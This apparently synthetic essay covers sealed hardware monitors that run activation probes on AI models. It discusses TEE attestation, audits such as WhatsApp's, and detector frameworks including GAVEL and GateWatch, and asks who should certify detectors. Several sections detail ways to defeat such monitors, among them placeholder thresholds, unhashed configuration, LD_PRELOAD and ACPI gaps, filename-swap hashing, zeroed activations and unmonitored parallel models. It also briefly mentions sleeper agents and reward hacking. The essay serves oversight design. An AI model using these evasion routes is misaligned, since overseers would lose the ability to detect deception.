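# Who chooses and certifies the detectors inside a sealed AI monitor

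## What a sealed monitor is and what a detector inside it does

A sealed monitor is protected hardware that reads an AI model's internal activity while the model runs and applies small detectors to it. Each detector looks for one property, such as deception by the model or a user's request for help with a cyberattack. "Sealed" means the company operating the model cannot alter the monitor or switch it off without outsiders being able to find out. The idea comes from AI governance, the field that works on rules for AI and ways to check that people follow them. Several of the parts exist, some in daily commercial use, but no deployed system combines them for a large model.

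The hardware can show an outsider which detector ran, but not whether it detects anything. Somebody has to decide what counts as deception, train a detector for it, test the result, and retire the detector when it stops working. The candidates for this work are the model's developer, an outside auditor, a government safety institute and a treaty body.

### From activations to an alarm

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, handles text in small pieces, or tokens, each about the size of a short word. Every token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for it, usually several thousand. These numbers are the activations. Taken singly they tell a human reader very little: Spanioli and David (2026), in *GATEWATCH*, note that individual values rarely correspond to a recognisable concept. Patterns across many of them can be informative,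 though, and the usual tool for picking out a pattern is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and gives a score for one property. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations (the activation vector), w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a single number, the offset. The expression w·h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. An alarm goes off when the score passes a threshold.

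Suppose a model had only three activations per token, and training had produced w = (1.5, 0.5, −1) and b = −1. For a token with h = (2, −1, 0.5), the weighted sum is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2. Adding the offset b gives 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73. This score triggers the alarm if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.8.

The weights come from labelled examples. A trainer collects texts with and without the property, runs them through the model, records the activations, and adjusts w and b until the first group scores near 1 and the second near 0. The formula needs no definition of "deception", so what a deception probe detects depends on how the examples were labelled.

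Real texts have many tokens, so a probe also needs a way to combine their scores, and the choice matters. Suppose one token in a hundred gives a total of 1, as above, and the other ninety-nine each give −3. The average is −2.96, which gives a score of about 0.05 and no alarm. Taking the highest token instead would give a score of 0.73. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at Google DeepMind, where probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A design that takes the maximum did better.

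A probe becomes a detector once somebody has set its threshold, the layers it reads, and the rule for what happens when it fires. That rule can call for a second check instead of a refusal. In one arrangement that Kramár and colleagues tested, very high and very low scores decided the case, and anything in between went to a large language model. Fewer than a tenth of cases went to the large model.

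Reading a model's activations can be less expensive than reading its text. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost nothing to the cost, whereas a second large model reading every conversation could double it. Spanioli and David ran 1,000 of their compact probes alongside a mid-sized model, which kept 97–98% of its normal speed. Text can also mislead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached a decision, so a model could say one thing and do another. Monitoring activations might also catch trouble before any harmful output appears, a benefit suggested in *AASE* (2026), a framework for such monitoring. How well probes do this for deception is a hard empirical question.

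### Why put a probe in protected hardware

Google and Anthropic both build probes to protect their own products. A company in that position can raise a threshold or drop a probe, and an outsider cannot check whether it has done so. This matters even if the company is honest, because operators have ordinary reasons to want a monitor that raises fewer alerts.

Monitoring costs money and annoys customers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that an earlier version of Anthropic's safeguards added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited its practical use. Probes have made cost much less of a problem. The newer system, which pairs a linear probe with larger classifiers, costs a fortieth as much as a heavier design the team had tried, and it flags 0.05% of traffic. Some false alarms remain, because any threshold trades them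 against missed cases. When Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds for their cyberattack probes, they gave the most weight to false alarms on harmless traffic, which is sensible for a product with so many users.

A regulator and a cloud provider might set the same detector's threshold differently. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that spots covert AI training from a chip's power draw, temperature and similar readings. They expect a regulator to accept more false alarms in order to miss nothing, and a cloud provider to want to avoid flagging legitimate customers. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, argue that pressure to keep up with rivals may also lead companies to release models without adequately checking the risks. States would be even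 more tempted to evade checks. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, expects "extreme incentives" to get around an agreement in secret, especially where each side suspects the other of doing so.

Hence the interest in hardware that the operator does not fully control. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is an isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. It encrypts what it keeps in memory, and RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes the protection as holding even when the surrounding operating system is compromised. A TEE can also report to outsiders what is running inside it. In outline, following Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, that works like this:

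1. The chipmaker burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the chipmaker publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. As software loads into the TEE, the hardware computes a hash of it, a short digital fingerprint that comes out differently if even one byte changes. This fingerprint is the measurement.
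3. An outsider sends the machine a fresh random number. The machine returns a signed statement containing the measurement and that number, so that nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one. The signed statement is an attestation.
4. The outsider checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value that the expected software ought to give.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tested the procedure on a safety filter. They ran an AI agent behind the filter in an Amazon TEE, so that a user could request an attestation along with the agent's answer. When they changed one line of the filter's code, the measurement was wrong in all ten trials. When they altered the attestation or the answer it covered, the check detected the change in all 100 trials.

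If a detector replaced that filter, with its weights, offset and threshold all inside the measured software, a regulator could tell whether the operator had moved the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8. This assumes that the chipmaker is trustworthy and that the measurement covers everything that matters, and neither can be taken for granted.

### The placeholder detector

The regulator learns only the identity of a file in this way. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on securing the relay services that pass requests to AI models, says attestation proves "code identity, not benignity". In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, their filter caught 54% of the unsafe chats in a standard set of user chats. The attestations would have been just as valid if it had caught 5%, and the team says nobody should advertise them as proof of safety.

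The extreme case is a placeholder detector, which loads, runs and passes attestation but gives no useful information about the property it is named for. Setting the threshold of the three-number probe above to 1 would make it a placeholder, because the sigmoid function never exceeds 1 and so no activations could trigger the alarm. The probe would still compute a score for every token, and the chip would still measure the file correctly and sign a true statement about it. A regulator reading the logs would see that a deception detector had run for months without an alarm, but a good detector monitoring an honest model would produce the same logs.

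Rahman and Tajdari raise a similar concern when they ask for attested monitoring software, so that nobody can swap in a classifier that "labels everything as inference" and so never reports any training. Attestation prevents the swap, but it doesn't help if the permissive classifier was on the approved list from the start. A placeholder can also appear without any cheating, because an engineer who is tired of false alarms and keeps raising the threshold will end up with a detector that never reports anything. Anyone allowed to read the file would spot a threshold of 1 in seconds, but a detector can be made ineffective in ways that are much harder to see.

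### The powers and who might hold them

Turning an idea of what to detect into a detector running in a sealed monitor requires seven decisions, and different bodies could make them.

| Power | What its holder decides | In the three-number example |
|---|---|---|
| Define | What counts as the property | Which texts carry the label "deceptive" |
| Train | Which examples the probe learns from | The values of w and b |
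| Test | What evidence shows that the detector works | The share of deceptive texts that it flags (recall) and the share of honest ones (false-positive rate) |
| Approve | Which detectors may serve | Whether the file's measurement goes on the accepted list |
| Load | Which approved detector runs on which machine | Copying the file into the TEE |
| Update | When a new version replaces the old one | New weights or a new threshold, and so a new measurement |
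| Withdraw | When a detector must stop serving | Striking the measurement off the list |

The threshold does not fit neatly into any one row. Setting it is a policy decision about how many missed cases people will accept in exchange for fewer false alarms, though it looks like a technical choice for whoever trains the probe.

The developer is the company that trained the model. It has the activations and knows the model best. It is often also the operator, though Ansari (2026) stresses in *Beyond Training* that one company may train a model and another serve it to the public. An auditor is an independent organisation such as AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. A safety institute is a government body that tests AI systems; Britain and Singapore each have one. A treaty body would answer to several states, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for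 nuclear material. No such body exists yet for AI.

Technical papers tend to leave open who should choose the detectors. O'Gara and colleagues favour government oversight in general, arguing that public bodies are freer of commercial incentives. Jin and colleagues name no institution and would rely on a community process of research, shared benchmarks and trial attacks to identify good filters. That may work for open-source filters that anyone can inspect, but it is harder to picture for a detector whose weights the public cannot see.

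### What exists and what is still a proposal

Probes informed by the work of Kramár and colleagues now run in Gemini, Google's public model. Cunningham and colleagues tested theirs on Anthropic's live traffic in shadow mode, where it scored conversations without acting on them. Both efforts look for misuse by users, not deception by the model. In each case, a single company defines the property to detect, trains the probe, tests it and decides whether to use it.

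Attested hardware is also on sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) records that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, comes with remote attestation and keys fused in at manufacture. Gloria Z describes private AI services from Apple, WhatsApp and Google that already rely on TEEs. Less is available to customers and regulators. Ansari reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 2026 and found that none offers attested model runs through its ordinary programming interface. He estimates that this is two to three years away and attributes the delay to product decisions, because the technology already exists. He rates activation monitoring as research-stage, and no vendor offers that to outsiders either. This is consistent with the probes in Gemini, which Google runs for its own use.

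Each prototype lacks something. The filter that Jin and colleagues sealed reads text, and the language model sits outside the TEE, so no activations reach the protected area. The filter also slowed responses by about a third. *BARE-AI* (2026) is a design for an on-chip monitor that reads statistics about activations, but it guards against attackers who corrupt a model by flipping bits in memory. *TERMon* (2026) built a monitor in hardware, with a false-positive rate of 1.03% over 8,000 ordinary inputs. However, it monitors an image classifier with about 600,000 parameters, far fewer than any current language model has.

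The candidate holders have come closest to cooperating in a pilot by Trask and colleagues, published in November 2026. Google loaded a proprietary Gemini model into an attested TEE on an H100, and the auditor AVERI tested it there with prompts that Google could not read. Singapore's safety institute did the same with its own prompts. The pilot ran tests rather than a standing monitor, and AVERI had to accept some Google code that it could not inspect.

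FlexHEG, a proposed extra processor in a tamper-proof casing that would keep verifiable records of what an AI chip does, is further off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes it as still requiring research and development. Certification is further behind than the hardware, and no body certifies activation detectors for a sealed monitor. Ansari found that none of the vendors offering evaluation reports signs the results cryptographically, so even trusting the record of a test requires trusting whoever ran it.

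## What hardware attestation proves about a loaded detector

Chips already on sale can sign a hash of a detector, which is the easy part of attesting it. It is harder to ensure that the hash covers everything affecting the detector's behaviour, and that the activations reaching the detector come from the model customers are using. A security audit of a WhatsApp service shows how easily engineers can leave something out of the hash. Methods for tying activations to the right model still either require a lot of computation or are incomplete.

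### From an approved file to a signed report

Somebody puts everything that defines the three-weight probe, including its offset of −1 and threshold of 0.5, into one file called the detector package. A regulator reviews the package, computes its hash and adds the hash to a list of approved detectors. When the operator starts the sealed monitor, the protected hardware hashes the package as it loads and reports the hash in an attestation. The regulator then checks whether that hash is on the list.

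The hardware can measure the package at launch as part of the monitor's software, so that changing a single weight changes the measurement of the whole monitor. The monitor can also start first and load the package afterwards, using a small program that hashes the package and rejects it if it isn't on the list. A regulator can then approve a new detector without approving the entire monitor again. Gloria Z describes a commercial version at Tinfoil, which offers private AI services. Its boot program runs first, enforces a configuration file that the measurement covers, collects attestations from attached devices such as GPUs, and adds the results to the signed report. With this approach, however, the hardware attests only to the loading program, and the regulator has to trust that program to check packages correctly.

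The regulator also needs to know which file produced a hash, since nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash. The best solution is a reproducible build, where anyone who compiles the published source code with the same tools gets an identical file and therefore the same hash. This should be easy for a detector package, which is mostly numbers, but it is much harder for the operating system and drivers around it. Gloria Z notes that full reproducibility is still not the norm.

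Attestation depends on the chipmaker's keys. Anyone who holds them can sign a valid report for any measurement without owning the chip. This risk matters most between rival states.

### What the package has to contain

The general requirement, which Gloria Z calls measurement completeness, is that the measurement must cover every component that influences how the system behaves. For a detector, those components include much more than the probe's weights.

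| Item in the package | What an operator could do if the hash left it out |
|---|---|
| Weights and offset | Replace the three weights with zeros, so that every token scores 0.27 |
| Threshold | Raise it to 1, so that no score triggers an alarm |
| Layers and tokens to read | Feed the probe a layer where the pattern is absent |
| Way of combining token scores | Switch from the highest score to the average, which lowers 0.73 to 0.05 in the earlier hundred-token example |
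| Hash of the target model | Run the probe on a retrained model that may represent the property differently |
| Number format | Round the activations more coarsely, which shifts scores close to the threshold |
| Rule for alarms | Send alarms to a log that nobody reads |
| Version numbers | Present an old detector as the current one |

The threshold is probably the item most likely to be left out of the hash, because operators want to adjust it and engineers usually keep adjustable settings in a separate configuration file. If the monitor reads that file after the hardware has taken its measurement, the operator can stop the detector from ever raising an alarm by setting the threshold to 1. The hardware will still measure the same package, the signature will still be valid, and the regulator will still find the hash on the approved list.

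### What auditors found at WhatsApp

WhatsApp's Private Processing runs a language model inside TEEs to summarise people's encrypted messages, and the design is supposed to stop even Meta, WhatsApp's owner, from reading them. It has no activation detectors, but it is a useful test case because it loads model weights and prompts into a sealed machine and proves to outsiders which ones it loaded, which is close to what a sealed monitor has to do.

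Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine WhatsApp's Private Processing system before launch. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on it with full access to the source code. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Meta resolved 16 completely and four partly before launch, and deliberately left the other eight, all of low or informational severity, unresolved.

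One high-severity problem was almost the same as the configuration-file problem. After the hardware had taken the measurement, the protected machine read environment variables from a disk supplied by the host computer. These variables are named settings that programs use when they start. One of them, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load an extra library into a program, so a Meta insider could have run their own code inside the TEE while the attestation still verified. Meta now restricts the characters allowed in these settings and checks for dangerous ones.

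Another gap involved ACPI tables, which a host uses to describe the available hardware to an operating system. The auditors wrote a table describing a fake device, and when the protected machine started, the table wrote a value they had chosen into its memory. The measurement did not change, because it did not include the tables. In a sealed monitor, an operator could use either gap to overwrite a threshold after the hardware had hashed the package.

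Even a hash that covers every file can miss something. WhatsApp's system hashed each file in a folder separately, put those hashes in alphabetical order of filename, and hashed the result:

folder hash = H( H(file 1) | H(file 2) )

The folder hash did not include the filenames. For example, a detector package built this way might contain a file called "deception" that sets the threshold at 0.5 and an apparently unused file called "spare" that contains 0.99. If an operator renames "deception" to "archive" and "spare" to "deception", the contents stay in the same order and the folder hash is identical, but the deception detector now has a threshold of 0.99. Hess and colleagues recommend packing the folder into a single archive that preserves the names, and hashing that.

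The WhatsApp audit's summary lists this issue as resolved, but its detailed entry marks it unresolved. In that entry, Meta responds that the files contain no executable code and that code review and access controls make the attack harder. The lack of executable code partly addresses the auditors' concern that someone could take over the machine. It wouldn't protect a detector, because changing one number is enough to disable it.

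The loading program can fail too. The auditors altered a file so that it no longer matched its published hash. The checking program printed an error and stopped, but the main service started anyway, and users could not tell. The WhatsApp app also failed to check which public log an approved measurement came from, so an entry in an unmonitored test log would have worked as well as one in the real log. Meta has since fixed both problems. The equivalent mistakes in a sealed monitor would be running an unapproved detector after a failed check and accepting a hash from a list of test detectors.

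Outsiders also could not rebuild the software from source, a harder problem that was only partly resolved. Somebody had compiled one component, the bootloader, by hand. Hess and colleagues describe how an engineer could swap in a version that compared only the first four bytes of a 32-byte hash. Four bytes allow about 4.3 billion combinations, few enough for a computer to find a malicious file that matches. Ordinary tests would show no difference in behaviour, and the measurement of the altered bootloader would go into the public log as part of a legitimate update.

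Trail of Bits regards these as gaps in implementation and deployment, and thinks TEEs can work for private AI if developers get the details right. That seems fair, given how many of the problems Meta could fix. The firm also expects other teams to repeat the mistakes, and advises them to test what happens when components misbehave. For a sealed monitor, that means trying to load a detector with the wrong threshold and checking that the monitor refuses to start.

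### A sealed filter with its classifier outside

Proof-of-Guardrail, the attested safety filter by Jin and colleagues, is the closest working example of the full chain. A wrapper program contains the filter and controls everything that passes in and out of an AI agent. The hardware measures the wrapper before the developer loads the agent, whose design stays private. For every answer, the TEE issues a new attestation containing the measurement and a hash of the question and answer. A user can therefore connect the filter to a particular answer, rather than just learn that it was running that day.

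Running in the TEE caused a slowdown of 25% to 38%, depending on the task. Producing an attestation took another tenth of a second, and a user could verify it in about five milliseconds. Renting the server cost 18.5 times as much as renting a basic machine without a TEE, but the increase was only from about 1 cent an hour to 19.

The measurement did not cover the safety classifier itself, a large gap that the team acknowledges. The filter relied on Llama Guard 3, a classifier with eight billion parameters, which the wrapper reached over the internet through an outside company's service. The measured code specified which service to call and how, but it could not guarantee what the service ran, so the service could have used a weaker classifier without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues leave it to users to decide whether to trust such services. An activation probe has an advantage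 here because it is small enough to fit inside the TEE.

The measurement also doesn't cover the agent, which might bypass the filter if it could run commands inside the TEE. The team suggests letting developers load only text prompts into the TEE.

The attested filter was still inaccurate. It missed nearly half of the unsafe chats, and about four in ten of its alarms were false. Users can check the measurement only if the code is public, but public code also lets a malicious developer practise getting past the filter.

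### Whether the activations come from the served model

A probe scores whatever numbers it receives. An operator could run an approved detector in a genuine TEE on a harmless model's activations while a different model answered the customers, and the detector's attestation would still be valid. A regulator therefore also needs evidence that the activations came from the model that produced the answer.

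One option is to extend the protected area to the model. Large models run on GPUs, which sit outside the main processor's TEE. Nvidia's H100 can attest to its own state and encrypt its connection to the processor, so a single report can cover both. Someone still has to check the GPU's part of the report. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a list of audit findings, reports that WhatsApp's GPU-based models did not verify Nvidia's attestation and rates the problem as high severity.

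Even if both were checked, the operator could still run an unmonitored model, because an attestation covers only one virtual machine. Gloria Z points out that the operator can start a second one on the same hardware, with another model and no monitoring, and that neither machine can detect the other. Ruling this out means accounting for all the computing power in a data centre, for instance by comparing declared work with power use and network traffic.

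#### Commitments made before the check

A cheaper approach is to make the provider commit to the model's activations before it knows which of them an outsider will check. Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, designed such a scheme to catch companies that advertise one model and serve a cheaper one. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as a long list of features of which only a few are active at once. The procedure is:

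1. For each token, the provider records the 32 strongest features at a published layer.
2. It combines the records in a tree of hashes. The single hash at the top fixes every record beneath it, and the provider publishes this hash with the answer.
3. The verifier picks tokens at random, and the provider reveals their records along with the hashes that show they belong to the tree.
4. The verifier compares the features with 96 reference patterns taken from the advertised model, and rejects the session if they differ too much.

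In an earlier scheme called SVIP, the verifier asked for evidence after the provider had answered, so a dishonest provider could serve customers from a cheap model and run the advertised one only for the verifier. Liu tested the new scheme against 17 kinds of substitution on models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, and it rejected all of them. It added at most 2.1% to running time when the server handled 32 requests together.

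Liu states that the commitment doesn't prove that the features came from the text the customer received. A provider could serve one model, run the advertised model on the side, and commit to the second model's features. In Liu's test this took 97% as long as honest service, so a company trying to save money would have little reason to do it. That argument doesn't apply to a sealed monitor, because an operator hiding a model from a deception detector is not trying to save money and may gladly pay to run both models. Liu suggests adding TEE attestation to close this gap, but that would again require trusting the hardware.

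#### Proofs of the whole computation

Cryptography can link a reply to a model without requiring trust in any chip. Anthropic has released FlashProve, a prototype developed with EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an outsider check a computation without seeing secret inputs such as the model's weights. The provider commits to the weights once, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. It can then prove that the committed model generated a given reply.

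Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives figures for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. A proof for a 1,024-token request takes up about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. Producing proofs takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. That makes it impractical to prove every reply. Proving one in a thousand, picked at random, would add roughly 7% to GPU time, which a regulator might think worthwhile.

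FlashProve also has gaps. Its developers used the proof assistant Lean to verify the protocol, but Help Net Security reports that they do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Song (2026) raises a more basic objection in *FlashProve-Next*. FlashProve proves a version of the model that uses whole numbers, whereas commercial services use floating-point numbers, which round differently. The two versions can disagree on long texts or when two possible next tokens are almost tied, and then an honest provider cannot produce a proof. The proof also covers the reply but not a detector score. Adding a linear probe's score would mean proving one extra weighted sum per token, which is very little work compared with the model.

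Song's alternative records the real floating-point computation and proves a random sample of it. Under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6.

Song also excludes some tricks as too exotic to defend against. In one, the provider sets all the activations for the prompt to zero above a certain layer, and the later layers still look consistent. A probe reading one of those layers would receive only zeros, so the three-number probe would give every prompt token a score of 0.27, whatever the prompt contained. Although this would be a strange way to save computing power, it is an obvious method for someone who wants to stop a detector from working.

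A valid proof of execution also does not show that the executed weights are meaningful. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) demonstrated this for language models.

### Signing the probe's readings

The systems described so far attest to software or to a model's replies. Geometry of Trust, an open-source proof of concept, instead produces a signed record of probe scores. It trains linear probes on a model's activations, then runs them on a new text. The same model, text and probes should give identical scores, so an auditor with access to the weights can repeat the measurement.

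The project's implementation plan, *geometry-of-trust*, lists the fields that the signature covers. They include hashes of the model and the input text, the number format, the time, and the scores from each layer. There are also three separate version numbers:

- The schema version identifies the record's format, so that software knows how to read it.
- The probe version changes when somebody retrains the probes.
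- The corpus version changes when somebody updates the labelled examples.

An earlier design used the probe version for the file format too, so a change in layout would have looked like a new detector. Separate version numbers make sense for any detector package, because a regulator has much more to review when the examples change than when the layout does.

Signing the scores themselves also lets a regulator who has them apply its own threshold instead of relying on the operator's. But the plan's basic format identifies the probe version only by a text label, without a hash of the probe's weights. Two different probes with the same label would produce records that look equally legitimate, a variant of the WhatsApp filename problem.

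The plan also allows for a record that has a valid signature but contains nothing useful. Each score comes with a confidence value, and the software raises a flag when confidence falls below a set level. If every score has a flag, the record is "valid but semantically empty", and the recipient should treat it as no signal. But the flag catches only probes that report low confidence. A probe with weights of zero and an offset of 10 would give every text a score above 0.9999 and never raise the flag.

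*Geometry of Trust*, by jade-codes, examined 13 value-related concepts in Qwen3.5, an open model. The concepts varied along only about 1.1 independent directions at the output layer, and about 3.2 when measured with activations from a middle layer. Thirteen signed scores could therefore contain little more information than one or three, and checking the signatures would not reveal this.

The hardware part does not exist yet. The plan is to copy activations directly from GPU memory into a TEE, so that the model's software could not tamper with them on the way. In the published code, an ordinary program stands in for the TEE, and jade-codes says that real use would need TEE hardware from Intel or AMD.

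Even with real hardware, whoever sets it up would still choose the probes. According to the plan, an operator who controls the protected area could load favourable ones. The corpus version has the same weakness, because it labels a set of examples that somebody had to choose. The plan concludes that even a perfectly repeatable probe is "sophisticated self-certification" unless an independent body is in charge of those examples.

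## Who defines, trains and supplies a detector

A detector needs a written definition of the property it detects, a corpus of labelled examples and a set of trained weights. Different organisations can supply each of these. The definition and corpus are ordinary text, so the same ones work for any number of models, but the weights only work on the model they were trained on.

A probe trained on one model generally can't be used on another, because each weight multiplies the activation at one fixed position in the list. Training a model starts from random numbers, so the 2,000th activation in one model is unrelated to the 2,000th in another. The lists also differ in length. Cunningham and colleagues describe a probe that reads all 46 layers of a model, with 4,096 activations in each, and so needs about 188,000 weights. On a model with 40 layers, some of those weights would have nothing to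 multiply. Even a new version of the same product can need new weights. The team ran its probe experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, then built the production probe on the activations of Sonnet 4.5. Whoever trains the weights therefore needs the model's activations, and with a closed model only the developer has them.

A corpus transfers between models much better. In an early experiment, Anthropic built probes for "sleeper agents", models that it had deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. The training examples were generic pairs of short exchanges in which a user asks whether the assistant is doing something dangerous, and the assistant answers yes in one version and no in the other. The pairs gave no hint of the trigger or the bad behaviour. Even so, in more than 99% of comparisons, the probes gave a higher score to a case where the model was about to misbehave than to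 a harmless one. The same pairs also produced good probes on several base models.

### GAVEL: shared texts, local weights

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, built a whole system on this split. They think a single probe for a broad category such as "cybercrime" raises too many false alarms, so they break bad behaviour into smaller elements. Their list has 23, including "threaten", "payment tools" and "masquerade as human". A detector then takes four steps:

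1. Somebody writes a few hundred short texts for each element. One for threats is "You will regret this unless you pay me." The team had GPT-4.1 write its texts and used 300 per element.
2. The model's owner tells the model to think about the element while revising each text, and records the activations for the words it generates. This worked better than simply having the model read the texts.
3. The owner trains a small neural network on those activations. It reads five tokens at a time and gives a probability for each of the 23 elements.
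4. The owner applies rules that join the elements with AND, OR and NOT. In the experiments, an element usually counted as present if it had appeared anywhere in the conversation.

The rule for phishing, where a scammer tricks people into giving up information, is:

create content AND (tell someone to click OR tell someone to provide something OR personal information)

Anyone can read a rule like this and argue with it. The rule for election propaganda is "create content AND electoral politics", which as written would also cover a neutral voter guide. A regulator might want to narrow that before approving it, and could do so without access to the model. Rozenfeld and colleagues also give the phishing rule in the plain syntax that users would type, but there the middle condition is "grant", a different element in their list. This is probably a slip, but a certifier would need to approve the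 formula that the monitor actually runs, not just the plain-syntax version.

The team tested GAVEL on nine types of misuse, mainly with Mistral-7B, an open model. For each type, the team used 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects, such as questions about an ethnic group's history for the racism rule. GAVEL's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on harmful and harmless cases, was 96%. An ordinary classifier trained on whole misuse categories reached 92%. It wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless conversations related to phishing, while GAVEL flagged almost none of them.

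The same texts and rules worked on four models from different developers, though the weaker models sometimes gave noisier activations. With texts written only in English, GAVEL also caught 86% to 98% of misuse in Spanish and Mandarin, depending on the type.

These results are encouraging but probably too favorable, because GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations. On two existing sets of everyday conversations, GAVEL wrongly flagged 0.8% of one and 8.8% of the other. Anthropic's production system flags 0.05% of its traffic, so 8.8% would be far too high for a detector that refuses requests. It is closer to the 5.5% of traffic that Anthropic's probe passes to a second classifier. GAVEL needs no harmless examples for training, which the team counts as an advantage, but training without them may partly explain the false alarms.

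Rozenfeld and colleagues took the idea of sharing rules from computer security. Snort compares network traffic with a list of known warning signs, and YARA does the same for files. Defenders around the world exchange rules for both. According to SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals*, researchers brought GAVEL to the Black Hat security conference in 2026, aiming to build a similar open collection of rules for AI.

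A YARA rule typically looks for particular bytes or text, so it gives the same result on every computer. A GAVEL rule refers to elements such as "threaten", which each owner trains its own network to recognise, so its results depend on that network. If two companies adopted the same phishing rule, one could still miss half the phishing because its network was poor. A shared rule book would standardise the definitions, but somebody would still have to test the trained network on every model.

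### GateWatch: a detector that people can read

In GAVEL, people can read the rules but not the network underneath. GateWatch, which Spanioli and David published in November 2026, makes the whole detector readable. It starts from the features of a sparse autoencoder, many of which match a recognisable concept. It turns each feature into a yes-or-no value based on whether the feature was active at the last token, at any token, or at least twice. It then combines a few of these values with logic gates.

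Spanioli and David illustrate this with a spam detector that has two features, one for offers and one for personal names. The detector flags "Get your free prize" because it contains an offer and doesn't end with a name, but it lets "Thanks, John" through. The real rules are also short, averaging 3.8 features and 3.5 gates. One that sorts IT requests from HR requests is a single OR between two features, and it beat a probe using all 16,384 features by more than 10 percentage points.

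This could help a certifier a lot. Some placeholders would be obvious without any test data, since a rule such as "offer AND NOT offer" can never trigger an alarm. A reader might also notice that a detector relies on an incidental feature of its training texts, which is hard to see in a list of several thousand weights.

The small rules are somewhat less accurate, averaging 80.5% across 24 tasks on the open model Gemma-2-9B, against 83.8% for the best ordinary probes. They did well where the answer depends on which concepts appear in a text, as with spam or clickbait, but worse on tasks about how statements relate to each other. On a set of questions about truthfulness, they trailed the large feature-based probe by 14 points. That is a bad sign for a deception detector, because whether a statement is deceptive depends on how it relates to what the model has reason to believe.

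Readability also depends on feature descriptions that someone else supplies. Software writes them, and Spanioli and David acknowledge that some are vague or wrong. A certifier could approve a sensible-looking rule about "offers" when the feature responds to exclamation marks. Someone also has to train a sparse autoencoder for the model, which adds another supplier to trust. Spanioli and David haven't yet tested whether people understand these rules better than the largest weights of a linear probe, or whether the detectors work on live traffic.

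### How companies make their probes today

Anthropic defines harmful help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in a "constitution", a set of written rules. Language models generate example conversations from it. When Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe, they replaced the simple harmful-or-harmless labels with scores for how harmful each example was, taken from a large classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4. The original labels gave similar results.

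Outsiders attack the finished system. Participants in a bounty programme spent about 1,736 hours making 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability. British and American government institutes and the nonprofit FAR.AI also attacked various versions. The work grew out of an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, which found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size. In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth reported that probes were part of Anthropic's working guardrails by November 2026.

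Google DeepMind relied more on people. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts select and label short attack prompts, along with harmless ones that look like attacks, such as a request to explain how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Other harmless examples came from Google's users, with personal information removed. The probe the team selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and missed 8.6% of short attacks. It missed 42% of the attacks when Gemini had rewritten them as stories.

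Outside suppliers are starting to appear. One is Goodfire, a startup that specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is cheating to get a good score on a task. The company presents them as a way to monitor models in real time and at scale.

### Three ways to divide the work

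Anthropic's approach is close to the easiest arrangement, in which the developer trains the detector and an auditor tests it. The auditor submits texts and receives scores, so the developer doesn't have to reveal its model, its corpus or the probe's weights. This should work well against honest mistakes, but it is much weaker against a developer that wants the detector to fail, because theory shows that tests alone cannot rule out a flaw that an untrusted trainer planted.

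An auditor could instead supply the training texts and leave the developer to fit the detector's weights. GAVEL allows this in principle, since outsiders can write the texts and only the model's owner needs access to the activations. The developer would then no longer decide what counts as deception, and several developers could use the same examples.

However, the auditor would struggle to supply realistic harmless examples. Google can draw on its own traffic, which an outsider normally can't use. The developer could contribute the harmless half of the corpus, but it might slip in deceptive texts labelled as honest, so the auditor would have to inspect it carefully.

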